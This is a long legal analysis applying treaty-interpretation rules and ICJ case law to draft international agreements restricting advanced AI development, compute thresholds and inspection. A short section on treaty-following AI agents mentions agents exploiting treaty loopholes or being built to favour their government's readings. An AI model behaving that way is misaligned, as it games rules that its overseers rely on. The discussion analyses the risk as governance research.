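Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the terms of a treaty in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers consider these elements together, without ranking them, though in practice they start with the words. The context is the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes. It also includes any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and any document from one party that the others accepted as related to it. If the United States published its own list of what counts as an AI chip on the day of signature, the list would be part of the context only if the other parties had accepted it.

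A treaty's object and purpose is what the treaty is for. Courts usually look for it in the preamble and often find more than one purpose. In the preamble of the Coalition draft, the parties warn of "the deaths of all people" but also declare that they want to preserve access to the benefits of AI.

Article 31(3) brings in material from outside the treaty: later agreements between the parties about its meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, as when a treaty defines the term. The Coalition draft, for example, defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Few engineers would call that technology, which was new around 2011, advanced today, but a party could not escape a duty by appealing to the ordinary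 meaning of "advanced".

Interpreters are supposed to consider drafting history last. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them use negotiating records to confirm a meaning, or to find one if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. In practice, both sides read the records from the start. If two governments negotiated an AI agreement quickly and in secret, there might be few records to consult.

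When a treaty has authentic texts in several languages, Article 33 gives them equal authority unless the parties agreed that one prevails. If the texts differ and the other rules of interpretation do not resolve the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. In *LaGrand* (2001), the ICJ considered whether its interim orders bind states, two years after the United States had executed a German citizen despite such an order. The English text of the Court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses *doivent* ("must"). The Court relied on the Statute's purpose and held that the orders were binding. A Chinese-American agreement would carry a similar risk. The Chinese text of the UN Charter uses 应 (*yīng*) where the English text uses "shall", and in everyday Chinese the same word often means only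 "should".

### "Assists, or does not impede"

Article I of the Coalition draft is a good test of these rules. In the version by Scher and colleagues, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" against the development of superintelligence in non-party states. The matching article of the Agency draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, reads "shall assist, or not impede".

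"Shall" is the standard English word for a treaty obligation, and governments care whether a clause uses it. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on developed countries' emission targets. "Undertakes to" is just as binding. The ICJ held in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) that "undertake" expresses a formal promise, not just an exhortation, and the nuclear-weapon states use it in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A bare "assists" is rarer in English treaties. A reluctant party could argue that it only describes what the parties expect to do, and contrast it with Article IV of the draft, where each party "shall report" large training runs.

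This argument would probably fail when the clause is read in context. Article I goes on to commit each party to carry out "all other obligations" in the agreement, and "other" implies that the preceding sentences contain obligations too. Article X uses the phrase "encouraged, but not obligated", so the drafters had wording for optional conduct and did not use it here. Even so, simply adding "shall" would end the argument.

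The word "or" makes a bigger difference. Suppose that the United States asks Malaysia, a party, to search cargo bound for a data centre in a non-party state. On the plainest reading, Malaysia can choose between helping and not interfering, so it breaches Article I only if it interferes. The United States would object that this makes "assists" redundant, and interpreters do avoid readings that leave a word without effect. It could argue that every party able to help must do so, and that not interfering is enough only for those that cannot help. It could also cite the agreement's purpose, which is to prevent human extinction.

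Malaysia has the better case. The sentence does not distinguish between states by capacity, and a grave purpose does not change "or" to "and". The drafters' commentary gives the United States less support than it might seem to. Scher and colleagues explain that a promise like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire nuclear weapons, would not be enough. But a duty not to interfere with other states' enforcement already goes beyond that promise. If the drafters wanted to require states to help, they could write "assists, and in no case impedes".

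The word "reasonable" limits the measures that a party must tolerate. A government could argue from context that a military strike is among the measures others must not impede, because Article I itself mentions "Protective Actions". Under Article 31(3), however, the interpreter must also consider the Charter's ban on the use of force. The ICJ did this in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had defended its attacks on Iranian oil platforms under a 1955 treaty with Iran, which allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court read that clause in the light of the law on force and held that the attacks did not qualify. By the same method, a measure that violates the Charter is not "reasonable", and a party that obstructs it does not break Article I.

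Finally, the clause covers measures by "other Parties" and does not mention the Coalition Technical Body. If the Director-General asked Malaysia for customs records about a non-party's chips, the clause would not require Malaysia to answer. It seems strained to treat the body's actions as measures by the parties on the ground that the parties together constitute the coalition under Article III, because Article IV names the body whenever a party owes it something, such as a report or access to training data. A party's duties to the body must therefore come from those specific articles, or from a general duty that no article contains.

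### A duty to cooperate that no article contains

In a dispute about whaling, the ICJ recognised such a general duty to cooperate. The 1946 whaling convention sets catch limits in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. Every party has a seat on the Commission, and a party that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. In 1982 the Commission adopted a moratorium that reduced the limits for commercial whaling to zero. But Article VIII lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit".

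Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme the following season. In 2005 it started a larger one, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, New Zealand intervened, and the International Court of Justice decided the case, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, in 2014.

Australia argued that a government may permit lethal research only when no other method will work. It cited resolutions and guidelines of the Whaling Commission as later agreement and later practice under Article 31(3). The Court disagreed. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish that the parties agreed on what Article VIII meant. The texts that had passed by consensus could be relevant to interpretation, but in them the Commission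 only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), Judge Greenwood also noted in a separate opinion that most of the recommendations cited for a narrow reading had passed by very small majorities.

The Court then gave Australia a weaker rule. It observed that the parties have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and should therefore give "due regard" to recommendations to assess non-lethal methods. The judges cited no article of the convention for this duty. They appear to have inferred it from the system as a whole, in which the Commission regulates whaling and the Committee reviews research permits before governments issue them. They also noted that all three states in the case accepted the duty, and Japan had conceded that it owed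 the recommendations due regard. The precedent is useful but rather weak, because a court would have to explain where the duty came from if a government conceded nothing.

The duty of due regard left Japan free to reject the recommendations, but it had to consider them first and be able to show that it had. At the hearing, a judge asked what analysis of non-lethal methods Japan had carried out before setting its targets, and Japan pointed to two documents, both about the earlier programme. One was a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement about that programme inside the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began, which called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that Japan had ever studied the alternatives.

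The Court treated this failure as evidence on the main question, whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and did not declare it a separate breach. Japan had also not properly explained its sample sizes, and it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales. The judges voted twelve to four that the permits were not for scientific research and that Japan must revoke them. They also held, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its formal duty to submit the research plan to the Committee in advance. Greenwood agreed on that point but doubted that Japan had fully complied with the duty to cooperate. A state can therefore meet its duty to submit documents and still lose the case because it gave too little consideration to the responses.

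This test of reasonableness would also suit the "reasonable measures" in Article I of the Coalition draft. The Court held that the purpose of a whaling permit "cannot depend simply on that State's perception" and expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision. A government that wanted Malaysia's cooperation would likewise have to show why it suspected the data centre and how a cargo search would help.

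Judge Yusuf objected in dissent that the test appears nowhere in the whaling convention and that assessing a research programme is the Scientific Committee's job. The objection would be stronger in an AI case, where judges would know even less about the science. But the majority asked for Japan's reasons and found very few, without ranking scientific methods against each other.

The victory did not last. Japan began a smaller Antarctic whaling programme in late 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and left the convention in 2019.

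### What technical guidance can do

An AI oversight body would issue a great deal of guidance. For example, a company might train several models, each below the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and then merge them. If the treaty doesn't settle whether this is one training run or several, the technical staff would have to advise on it. If the treaty gives the body power to decide such questions, as the Coalition draft does for some thresholds, the parties must follow its decision. Otherwise, the advice has the same legal status as a resolution of the International Whaling Commission.

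The weight of the guidance then depends on who agreed to it. It can show what the treaty means if every party supported it, but not if some opposed it, although the opponents would still owe it due regard. A decision by the Coalition draft's two-member Executive Council is not an agreement between all the parties, and another party could fairly object that it was not consulted. Guidance from the Agency draft's conference could carry more weight if the conference worked by consensus.

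The most detailed treatment of these questions is the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, a set of thirteen conclusions from 2018. The Commission is a group of legal experts that drafts statements of international law for the UN. The General Assembly (2018) took note of the conclusions and brought them to governments' attention. They are not binding, but courts and governments cite them. The Commission concluded that a decision by a conference of parties counts as a later agreement if it expresses real agreement on the treaty's meaning, whatever procedure the conference used. Consensus alone does not prove such agreement, since a state may join a consensus only to let a meeting end.

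Another conclusion covers expert treaty bodies, such as the UN's human rights committees, whose members serve in a personal capacity. Their pronouncements may lead to an agreement between the parties, but a party's silence is not presumed to mean acceptance. The staff of an AI agency would not strictly fit this description, because they would work for an international organisation. The same caution should still apply to their pronouncements. A ministry with two officials working on AI will leave most technical notices unanswered, and it would be unfair to treat its silence as consent.

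Drafters who want guidance to matter should therefore state the duty expressly rather than leave judges to infer it. A clause could require each party to follow the body's guidance or send written reasons for not doing so within, say, sixty days. An inspector could then check whether a party had given the guidance due regard, and the written reasons would provide the record that Japan lacked.

### How technical terms age

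Words change meaning during the life of a treaty, and words about technology change quickly. In the leading case, the ICJ interpreted an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that placed the San Juan River under Nicaraguan sovereignty but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate its lower course *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua argued that *objetos* meant goods, so the right did not cover Costa Rican tour boats. The ICJ read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce", partly because both governments had translated it that way in an arbitration in the 1880s.

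Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "commerce" covered only trade in goods. The Court replied that, as a general rule, parties are presumed to intend a generic term's meaning to evolve if they must have known it was likely to and the treaty is of very long or unlimited duration. Commerce now includes carrying paying tourists, so the right covered tourist boats. It did not cover Costa Rican police boats, since policing is not commerce on any reading. Judge Skotnikov reached the same result on tourism on the more cautious ground that Nicaragua had let the tour boats use the river for years.

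China lost a similar argument at the World Trade Organization in 2009. When it joined in 2001, it agreed to open the distribution of sound recordings to foreign firms, and it later argued that this covered only physical objects such as CDs. The appeal judges held that the terms were generic enough to include distribution over the internet. China therefore has good reason to consider how broadly the definitions in an AI treaty could be read.

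In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that later agreements and practice can help show whether the parties intended a term to evolve, a more cautious position than a general rule that old words take new meanings. It added that such practice is presumed to interpret a treaty, not amend it. An AI body could therefore clarify a term through practice over the years, but it could not replace the term that way.

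The Coalition draft contains both kinds of term. It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The presumption from the San Juan case fits this definition well, because it does not mention any type of software or amount of computation and the agreement could last for decades. The Strict Threshold is a number, 10^24 FLOP, and it will mean the same in 2046 as it does now. The capability that can be achieved with that much computation will change, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the threshold five years from now would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The draft restricts research in order to slow this trend, but if the restrictions fail, the threshold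 would have to be formally changed, because no interpreter can read 10^24 as 10^22.

The argument for open terms is that developers will work around closed ones. Scher and colleagues call superintelligence "a moving target" and warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods outside the definition. But open terms can cover too much, as the drafters admit in their text. Their definition of AI is so wide that it might include a spellchecker.

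Fixed terms are easier to apply. A company can calculate in advance whether its training run is legal, and a prosecutor can prove a violation. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about wording, and they cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty only partly supports their case, because a number can make a rule's meaning clear without settling whether a state has broken it. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but during the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on seismic readings that experts interpreted differently.

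A worse problem with the open definition is that it is almost impossible to prove that a system meets it. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, and by the time there was clear evidence, the agreement would have failed. Article II of the draft therefore says that AI development that exceeds the numerical limits in Article IV without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so an inspector does not have to prove that aim separately. The clause gives the accused state no way to rebut the assumption.

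This solution has a gap for development in non-party states, which is what Article I concerns. The assumption applies to development "in violation of the limits" in Article IV, but those limits bind only parties, so a state that never joined cannot violate them. A party that did not want to cooperate against a non-party's enormous training run could argue that the assumption does not apply and that someone must first prove that the run aims at superintelligence. The treaty's purpose favours reading "limits" as numerical thresholds, whoever exceeds them, and that reading seems right between the parties. Replacing "in violation of" with "above" would remove any doubt.

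On balance, it makes sense for the treaty to state what it forbids in an open term and to add a number that makes the prohibition usable. Without the number, the treaty would be hard to enforce, and it would soon be obsolete if it relied on the number alone.

### AI agents as interpreters

Governments may eventually have AI systems do some of this interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to obey instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. Each government could then show the others that the agents it uses in areas such as military logistics or intelligence would refuse an order to breach the treaty. The paper presents this as a way to make commitments credible with less intrusive monitoring.

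Such an agent would have to interpret the treaty every time it decided whether to act. The paper considers two methods. The agent could apply the ordinary Vienna Convention rules, or the parties could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral body to settle doubtful points. The second method looks safer for a clause like Article I of the Coalition draft. An American agent and a Chinese agent could both apply the Vienna rules competently and still disagree about what "or" means, as good lawyers would. A government could also build its agents to prefer readings that served its interests. The paper lists agents exploiting loopholes, with or without a government's orders, among the main risks to AI agreements.

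The proposal relies on a stable, certified text to which the parties align their agents, but under Article 31(3) a treaty's meaning also depends on the parties' later agreements and practice. An agent aligned only to the text of the 1858 treaty, for example, might have turned away tour boats on the San Juan. The parties would have to keep a shared file of agreed interpretations, update every agent from it, and decide who may add to it. Technical guidance already raises this last problem, but an agent would apply a disputed entry at once and in thousands of cases.

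The paper also argues that international law should attribute the agents' actions to the state that deploys them. If it did, an agent's misreading of the treaty could put that state in breach, however carefully the engineers had worked. The agents' conduct might even count as subsequent practice in applying the treaty. That seems doubtful for now, because practice affects a treaty's meaning only when it shows that the parties agree on its interpretation, and governments can hardly agree through actions that no official has noticed.

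## What good-faith cooperation requires

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 2(2) of the UN Charter applies the same rule to members' obligations under the Charter. Performing a treaty in good faith means carrying it out honestly and in a way that serves its purpose. For example, a party required to give an AI agency a list of its chip clusters would break the rule by sending ten thousand pages of unsorted invoices, even if every cluster appeared somewhere in them.

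Good faith governs how a state performs its duties, but it does not create any. In 1986, Nicaragua sued Honduras at the International Court of Justice over armed attacks across their border. Honduras argued that good faith barred Nicaragua from going to court until the Contadora process, regional talks mediated by several Latin American governments, had ended. In *Case concerning Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), the Court held that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". It did not need to decide whether Nicaragua had committed itself to the talks, because it found that the initial Contadora procedure had ended by the time Nicaragua sued.

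A government that accuses another of bad faith towards an AI body must therefore first identify a duty. That duty can come from an express clause or, as in the *Whaling* case, from the legal relationship between a state and an organisation.

### The health office in Alexandria

The Court examined such a relationship in an advisory opinion, which is its non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN organ or agency. The World Health Organization had run its eastern Mediterranean office from Alexandria since 1949, when it took over an Egyptian health bureau. After Egypt signed the Camp David accords with Israel in 1978, Arab governments wanted the office out of Egypt, and in May 1980 a regional subcommittee recommended moving it to Amman as soon as possible.

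Section 37 of Egypt's 1951 agreement with the WHO, which covered the organisation's privileges and immunities, let either side ask to revise the agreement. If they failed to agree within a year of negotiations, either could end it on two years' notice. WHO members disagreed about whether moving the organisation's regional office out of Egypt counted as "revising" the agreement. If it did, Egypt would have up to three years of negotiations and notice. The members put the question to the International Court of Justice before deciding whether to move the office.

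In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the International Court of Justice, by twelve votes to one, drew three duties from the obligations of cooperation and good faith that a host state and an organisation owe each other. It did so without settling what "revise" meant in the agreement. Egypt and the WHO had to consult in good faith about the conditions for moving the WHO's office. If the WHO then decided to move it, they had to negotiate the arrangements so as to disturb the office's work and Egypt's interests as little as possible. Whichever side wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice. The Court left the length of the notice to the two sides, but mentioned the twelve months in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention as one indication.

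Nobody disputed that the WHO could choose where to put its offices, and the opinion left it free to do so. The duties affected only how and when it could leave Egypt. The office stayed in Egypt, though it later moved to Cairo.

The same reasoning would apply to WAICO and its seat in Shanghai. If China wanted the organisation to leave, or the members wanted to move it to Brasília, each side would have to consult the other and give notice, even if their agreement had no clause on the subject. The duties also bind the organisation, so an AI agency could not close a monitoring centre in a member state without first consulting that state and giving notice.

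It is less clear how much the opinion helps against a member that hosts nothing. The Court did observe that "the very fact" of Egypt's membership entailed mutual obligations of cooperation and good faith, and a lawyer for an AI agency would quote this. But the three specific duties came from a host relationship that had lasted thirty years and involved a large staff. The Court did not explain what an ordinary member owes, though it came closer to doing so in its 2025 opinion on Israel and the UN. According to the Court's summary of the earlier opinion, Judge Morozov also objected that his colleagues had replaced the WHO's questions with their own.

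### Two mills on the River Uruguay

A dispute over two paper-pulp mills shows what happens when a treaty does set out specific steps for cooperation and a state skips them. The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Their 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, created a joint commission (CARU, from its Spanish initials). A state planning works that might affect the river had to inform the commission first, and the commission had 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If it might, or if the commission could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond, and if it objected, the two had another 180 days to reach agreement. If they failed, either could take the dispute to the ICJ.

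Uruguay approved a Spanish company's mill in October 2003 and a much larger Finnish one in February 2005 without following these steps. The commission had asked for information about the Spanish mill several times, beginning in October 2002, and had received only a summary written for the public. The government gave the commission no documents on the Finnish mill. Argentina sued in May 2006.

Uruguay had several defences, and the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) disposes of each in a way that would carry over to an AI body:

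- Uruguay argued that the commission was only a channel between two governments, which they were free to bypass. The judges replied that the commission was an organisation with its own legal personality and a central role in the treaty, and that neither state could unilaterally replace it with other channels.
- Uruguay pointed out that the companies themselves had told the commission about the mills. The judges held that the duty belonged to the state, so information from companies could not discharge it.
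- Uruguay had followed its own environmental legislation, but domestic law is no excuse for failing to perform a treaty.
- In 2004 the two foreign ministers had agreed on a different way of sharing information. The judges accepted that such a deal could in principle replace the treaty's procedure, but Uruguay had never sent the information it promised under the deal.

Uruguay also let construction go ahead while the two governments were still negotiating. It described the foundations of the Finnish mill as preparatory work, but the Court treated them as part of the construction and found a further breach, because talks have no purpose if one side carries out the disputed plan in the meantime. This restriction ended when the talks failed on 3 February 2006. From then on, Uruguay could build "at its own risk" without Argentina's consent, even while the case was pending.

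The judges rejected Argentina's other main claim, that the mill polluted the river, by eleven votes to three. They held that Argentina had to prove the pollution, even if the treaty called for a precautionary approach, and found no conclusive evidence of harm since the mill started operating in November 2007.

The remedy was therefore slight. By thirteen votes to one, the Court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations, and it held that this declaration was sufficient satisfaction, which is reparation that acknowledges a wrong without undoing it or paying for it. Argentina had wanted the mill dismantled, but the judges refused because Uruguay had been free to build once the talks ended and had broken no rule on pollution. The mill, which Payne (2010) describes as one of the largest in the world, kept running. The judges also refused to order compensation for lost tourism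 and farming, or a guarantee that Uruguay would not do the same again.

Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the Court for drawing an artificial line between procedural and substantive obligations, which ruled out any remedy except satisfaction. Their criticism is reasonable, because the procedure existed so that Argentina could influence the project before it was built, and a declaration four years after Argentina sued could not restore that chance. But Argentina had no right to veto the mill, so an order to demolish it would have given Argentina more than the treaty did.

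### A training run that starts before the notice

Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to notify the oversight body before a large training run, and a government licenses a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP without doing so. On the reasoning in *Pulp Mills*, the government is in breach as soon as it grants the licence, whether or not the model is dangerous. It cannot rely on the company's press release as notice or on its own licensing law as an excuse. It would also struggle to argue that the first weeks of training were only a test if the company used the results in the final model.

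The government might face few consequences for the breach. If the treaty requires only notice and consultation, the government could have gone ahead once the talks ended, and a court following *Pulp Mills* would probably declare the breach and let the company keep the model. The problem is worse because training can finish before consultation does. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their peak speed would finish the run in roughly two weeks, while the river commission's first deadline alone was 30 days and its full procedure could take more than a year.

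A finished model is also harder to undo than a mill. When Argentina asked for an interim order in 2006, the Court reasoned that building the mill could not create a *fait accompli*, because the Court could still rule on it later. A company can copy a finished model to another country in an afternoon, and a court could not reliably recover every copy.

The result should be different if the treaty requires approval, as the Coalition draft does for runs of this size. Uruguay kept its mill because it was entitled to build without Argentina's consent. A government that started a run without required approval had no right to do so, so an order to delete the model, or at least to stop using it, would be much closer to an appropriate remedy. Drafters who prefer a notification system could get a similar effect by stating the consequence in the treaty, for example by requiring a party to keep any model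 from an unnotified run sealed until the body has finished its review.

### Conduct, result and due diligence

Some treaty duties are obligations of result, which a state meets only by achieving a specific outcome. Others are obligations of conduct, which it meets by making a proper effort, even if the effort fails. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that the duty to prevent pollution was an obligation of result, so any harmful pollution would put Uruguay in breach. The International Court of Justice held that it was an obligation of conduct, which required Uruguay to act with due diligence.

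Due diligence is the effort that other states can reasonably expect of a government in the circumstances. The Court held that a government must pass suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise public and private operators. It must also assess the effects of works that might harm the river before it allows them. The Court found that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border, though each state decides what its assessment contains. McIntyre notes in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the Court also connected due diligence with notifying other states of new projects. A state that fails to notify others of a risky project is therefore not being diligent, even if the project is well engineered.

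Miotti's compute-cap draft contains both types of obligation. The duty to report the locations of large concentrations of chips is an obligation of result, because a report is either accurate or not. The duty to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty is an obligation of conduct. A government would not necessarily breach this duty if a company hid a training run from a competent, well-funded regulator, but it probably would if the regulator had three employees and never visited a data centre.

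A state cannot escape an obligation of conduct by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, without requiring proof that Serbia could have stopped it. But the court awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the killings. A breach of an obligation of conduct is easier to establish than a breach of an obligation of result, but the injured state may receive little more than a declaration that the breach occurred.

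The International Court of Justice returned to due diligence on 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It said diligence involves taking precautionary measures where necessary, considering science and international standards, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate. A state's duties also depend on its capabilities, so in an AI case the United States would have to do much more than Togo. The Court added that obligations of conduct can be just as onerous as obligations of result, and that some duties have features of both.

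The Court set a "stringent" standard of diligence for climate change. It relied on the UN climate panel's work, which it regarded as having established the risk beyond dispute. AI has no comparable body of agreed findings. If the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI produces such findings, governments will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risks.

The same opinion confirmed that states have a duty under customary law to cooperate in protecting the environment. The judges reasoned that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve nothing meaningful, and that states share an interest in the environment that they must manage in good faith. Both reasons fit dangerous AI rather well. A country that restrains its own laboratories gains little if another country's laboratories carry on.

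That does not mean a customary duty to cooperate on AI already exists. The Court inferred the environmental duty from decades of treaties, declarations and state practice, whereas AI has only a few recent instruments, most of them non-binding. A broader rule, which dates from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, is that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. This rule would probably cover a government that tolerated AI-run cyberattacks from its territory, but it would not oblige that government to reply to an oversight body.

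### Promises to negotiate

Negotiators who cannot agree on an inspectorate often promise to continue negotiating one. Miotti's draft contains three pledges to negotiate. Article VI covers a verification agency. Under Article V, each party recognises the need for a protocol allowing "investigation by independent evaluators within their borders" and undertakes to negotiate towards it. Article IX commits the parties to talks on ending and preventing an AI arms race.

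These promises are binding. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a war in the 1880s, tried for years to establish that Chile had a legal duty to negotiate giving it sovereign access to the sea. It relied on diplomatic notes, joint declarations, statements by Chilean ministers and resolutions of the Organization of American States. In *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), the ICJ rejected all of these grounds and ruled for Chile by twelve votes to three. It held that states are free to negotiate or not unless they have shown an intention to be legally bound to do so, and that decades of talks and expressions of willingness did not show that intention. Miotti's "undertakes to engage in good-faith negotiations", in a ratified treaty, would meet this test, unlike a summit communiqué in which governments "look forward" to discussing an AI agency.

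The parties would then owe a serious attempt. The classic authority is *Lac Lanoux* (1957), an arbitration between France and Spain. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees through a power station and return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty and its additional act required France to get Spain's agreement first. The arbitrators held that France had to consult Spain and give its interests reasonable weight, but did not need its consent. France had met this standard, partly by changing its plans so that Spain would lose no water. A party to Miotti's treaty could likewise reject a proposed agency after considering it properly, and would not be in breach merely because the talks failed.

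The ICJ went further in 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked only whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful, but the judges ended their answer with a unanimous paragraph on disarmament. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The Court interpreted this as a duty both to negotiate and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion, and described it as an obligation to achieve a precise result.

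This reading would help a government that wanted the AI agency. The case for a duty to conclude the talks is, if anything, stronger under Article VI of the compute-cap draft than it was in 1996, because an agency to verify compliance is a more definite result than disarmament "in all its aspects". Miotti's Article IX copies much of the nuclear clause's wording, but ending an AI arms race is a vaguer goal, and it would be difficult to say when the parties had reached it.

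Thirty years after the opinion, the nuclear powers have still not concluded disarmament negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, brought cases about this against Britain, India and Pakistan. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three without examining the talks, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The British case was decided by the president's casting vote. A duty to conclude negotiations is also hard to reconcile with the older rule, which the Court repeated in *Pulp Mills*, that a duty to negotiate does not imply a duty to reach agreement. The sensible reading is that a party must keep working towards the result but need not accept any particular text.

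Under Miotti's Article V, every party recognises the need for outside investigation within its borders. A party can still dispute who the evaluators are, how much warning they give and which trade secrets they may see, but it cannot reject all foreign evaluators on principle without contradicting what it has signed.

The main weakness of these pledges is that they have no deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is stricter about inspections than about disarmament. Under Article III, a state joining the treaty must start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA by the time it joins, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months. North Korea still missed this deadline, joining in 1985 and having no agreement in force until 1992. But it was clearly late, whereas under Miotti's draft a party could still be negotiating after ten years and claim to be on schedule.

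### Whether good faith is too vague to enforce

Sceptics can fairly object that a standard this loose does little to constrain a reluctant government. Kolb's *Principles as Sources of International Law* (2006) lists an "open-ended legal standard" among the concepts of good faith. A government's motives are hard to prove, and two honest governments can disagree about what a treaty's purpose requires. An official who wanted to delay an AI agency could describe almost any delay as caution.

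Courts and arbitrators have judged good faith partly by states' conduct instead of their motives. The *Lac Lanoux* tribunal gave examples of breaches of the duty to negotiate: breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delays, disregard of agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the ICJ added insisting on one's own position without contemplating any change to it. Under *Pulp Mills*, going ahead with the disputed project during talks is another sign of a breach. In the *Whaling* case, Japan's inability to show that it had considered the alternatives counted against it.

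A tribunal can judge whether a state has cooperated in good faith from records such as letters, minutes and construction permits. If a government cancelled four meetings in a row on the AI agency, never commented on a draft and meanwhile approved a data centre designed to keep evaluators out, the tribunal could find bad faith without evidence of what the ministers were thinking.

Bad faith is still hard to prove because courts presume that states act in good faith. Greece accused its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, of negotiating in bad faith over that country's name. The ICJ held in 2011 that Greece had not proved this, although some sixteen years of talks had failed to settle the dispute. A careful government can also stall without showing any of the listed signs of bad faith. It can send a large delegation to every meeting, answer letters on time, make small concessions and find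 a new technical problem in each draft. If the parties had only promised to negotiate, the others could do little about this. They would need a clause that took effect without that government's agreement, such as one letting an interim team of evaluators start work if the parties had not agreed on an agency within two years.

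## Reporting, access and inspection, and the domestic law they need

The main arms control treaties leave as little as possible to good faith. They specify what a state must declare, what it must report later, when it must admit inspectors, which questions it must answer and how it must control its companies. The Coalition draft contains all of these duties, and most are stricter than those states have accepted for nuclear plants or chemical factories.

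### Declaring and reporting

Inspectors need a list of sites and materials to check. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of all its nuclear material, gives the agency an opening inventory and reports later changes. The state also gives the agency design information for each plant, which helps inspectors work out where someone could divert material.

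The list is of limited use if the state leaves something off it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA staff had visited for years. The staff had checked only the declared material in the declared buildings. In 1997 the agency responded with a model Additional Protocol, and more than 140 states now have one in force. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges.

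Scher and colleagues propose a similar inventory of chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would give the Coalition Technical Body a register of every covered cluster, with the location, type and quantity of its AI chips and any serial numbers. The party would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had arranged to certify their destruction, so that a government could not hide working chips by listing them as scrap.

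Article IV also requires a government to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, whether the developer is a ministry, a company or a university. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body can ask for further documents and can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data.

In practice this report is an application for permission, because inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit their objections to that ground or set a deadline for their decision. A laboratory in Brazil could therefore wait months for American and Chinese approval.

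The number of applications could also be a problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would reach the reporting threshold in about a week, and renting them for that long costs less than $10,000 at recent prices. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas thousands of universities and small firms could afford a run of this size. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the technical body would probably have to grant many.

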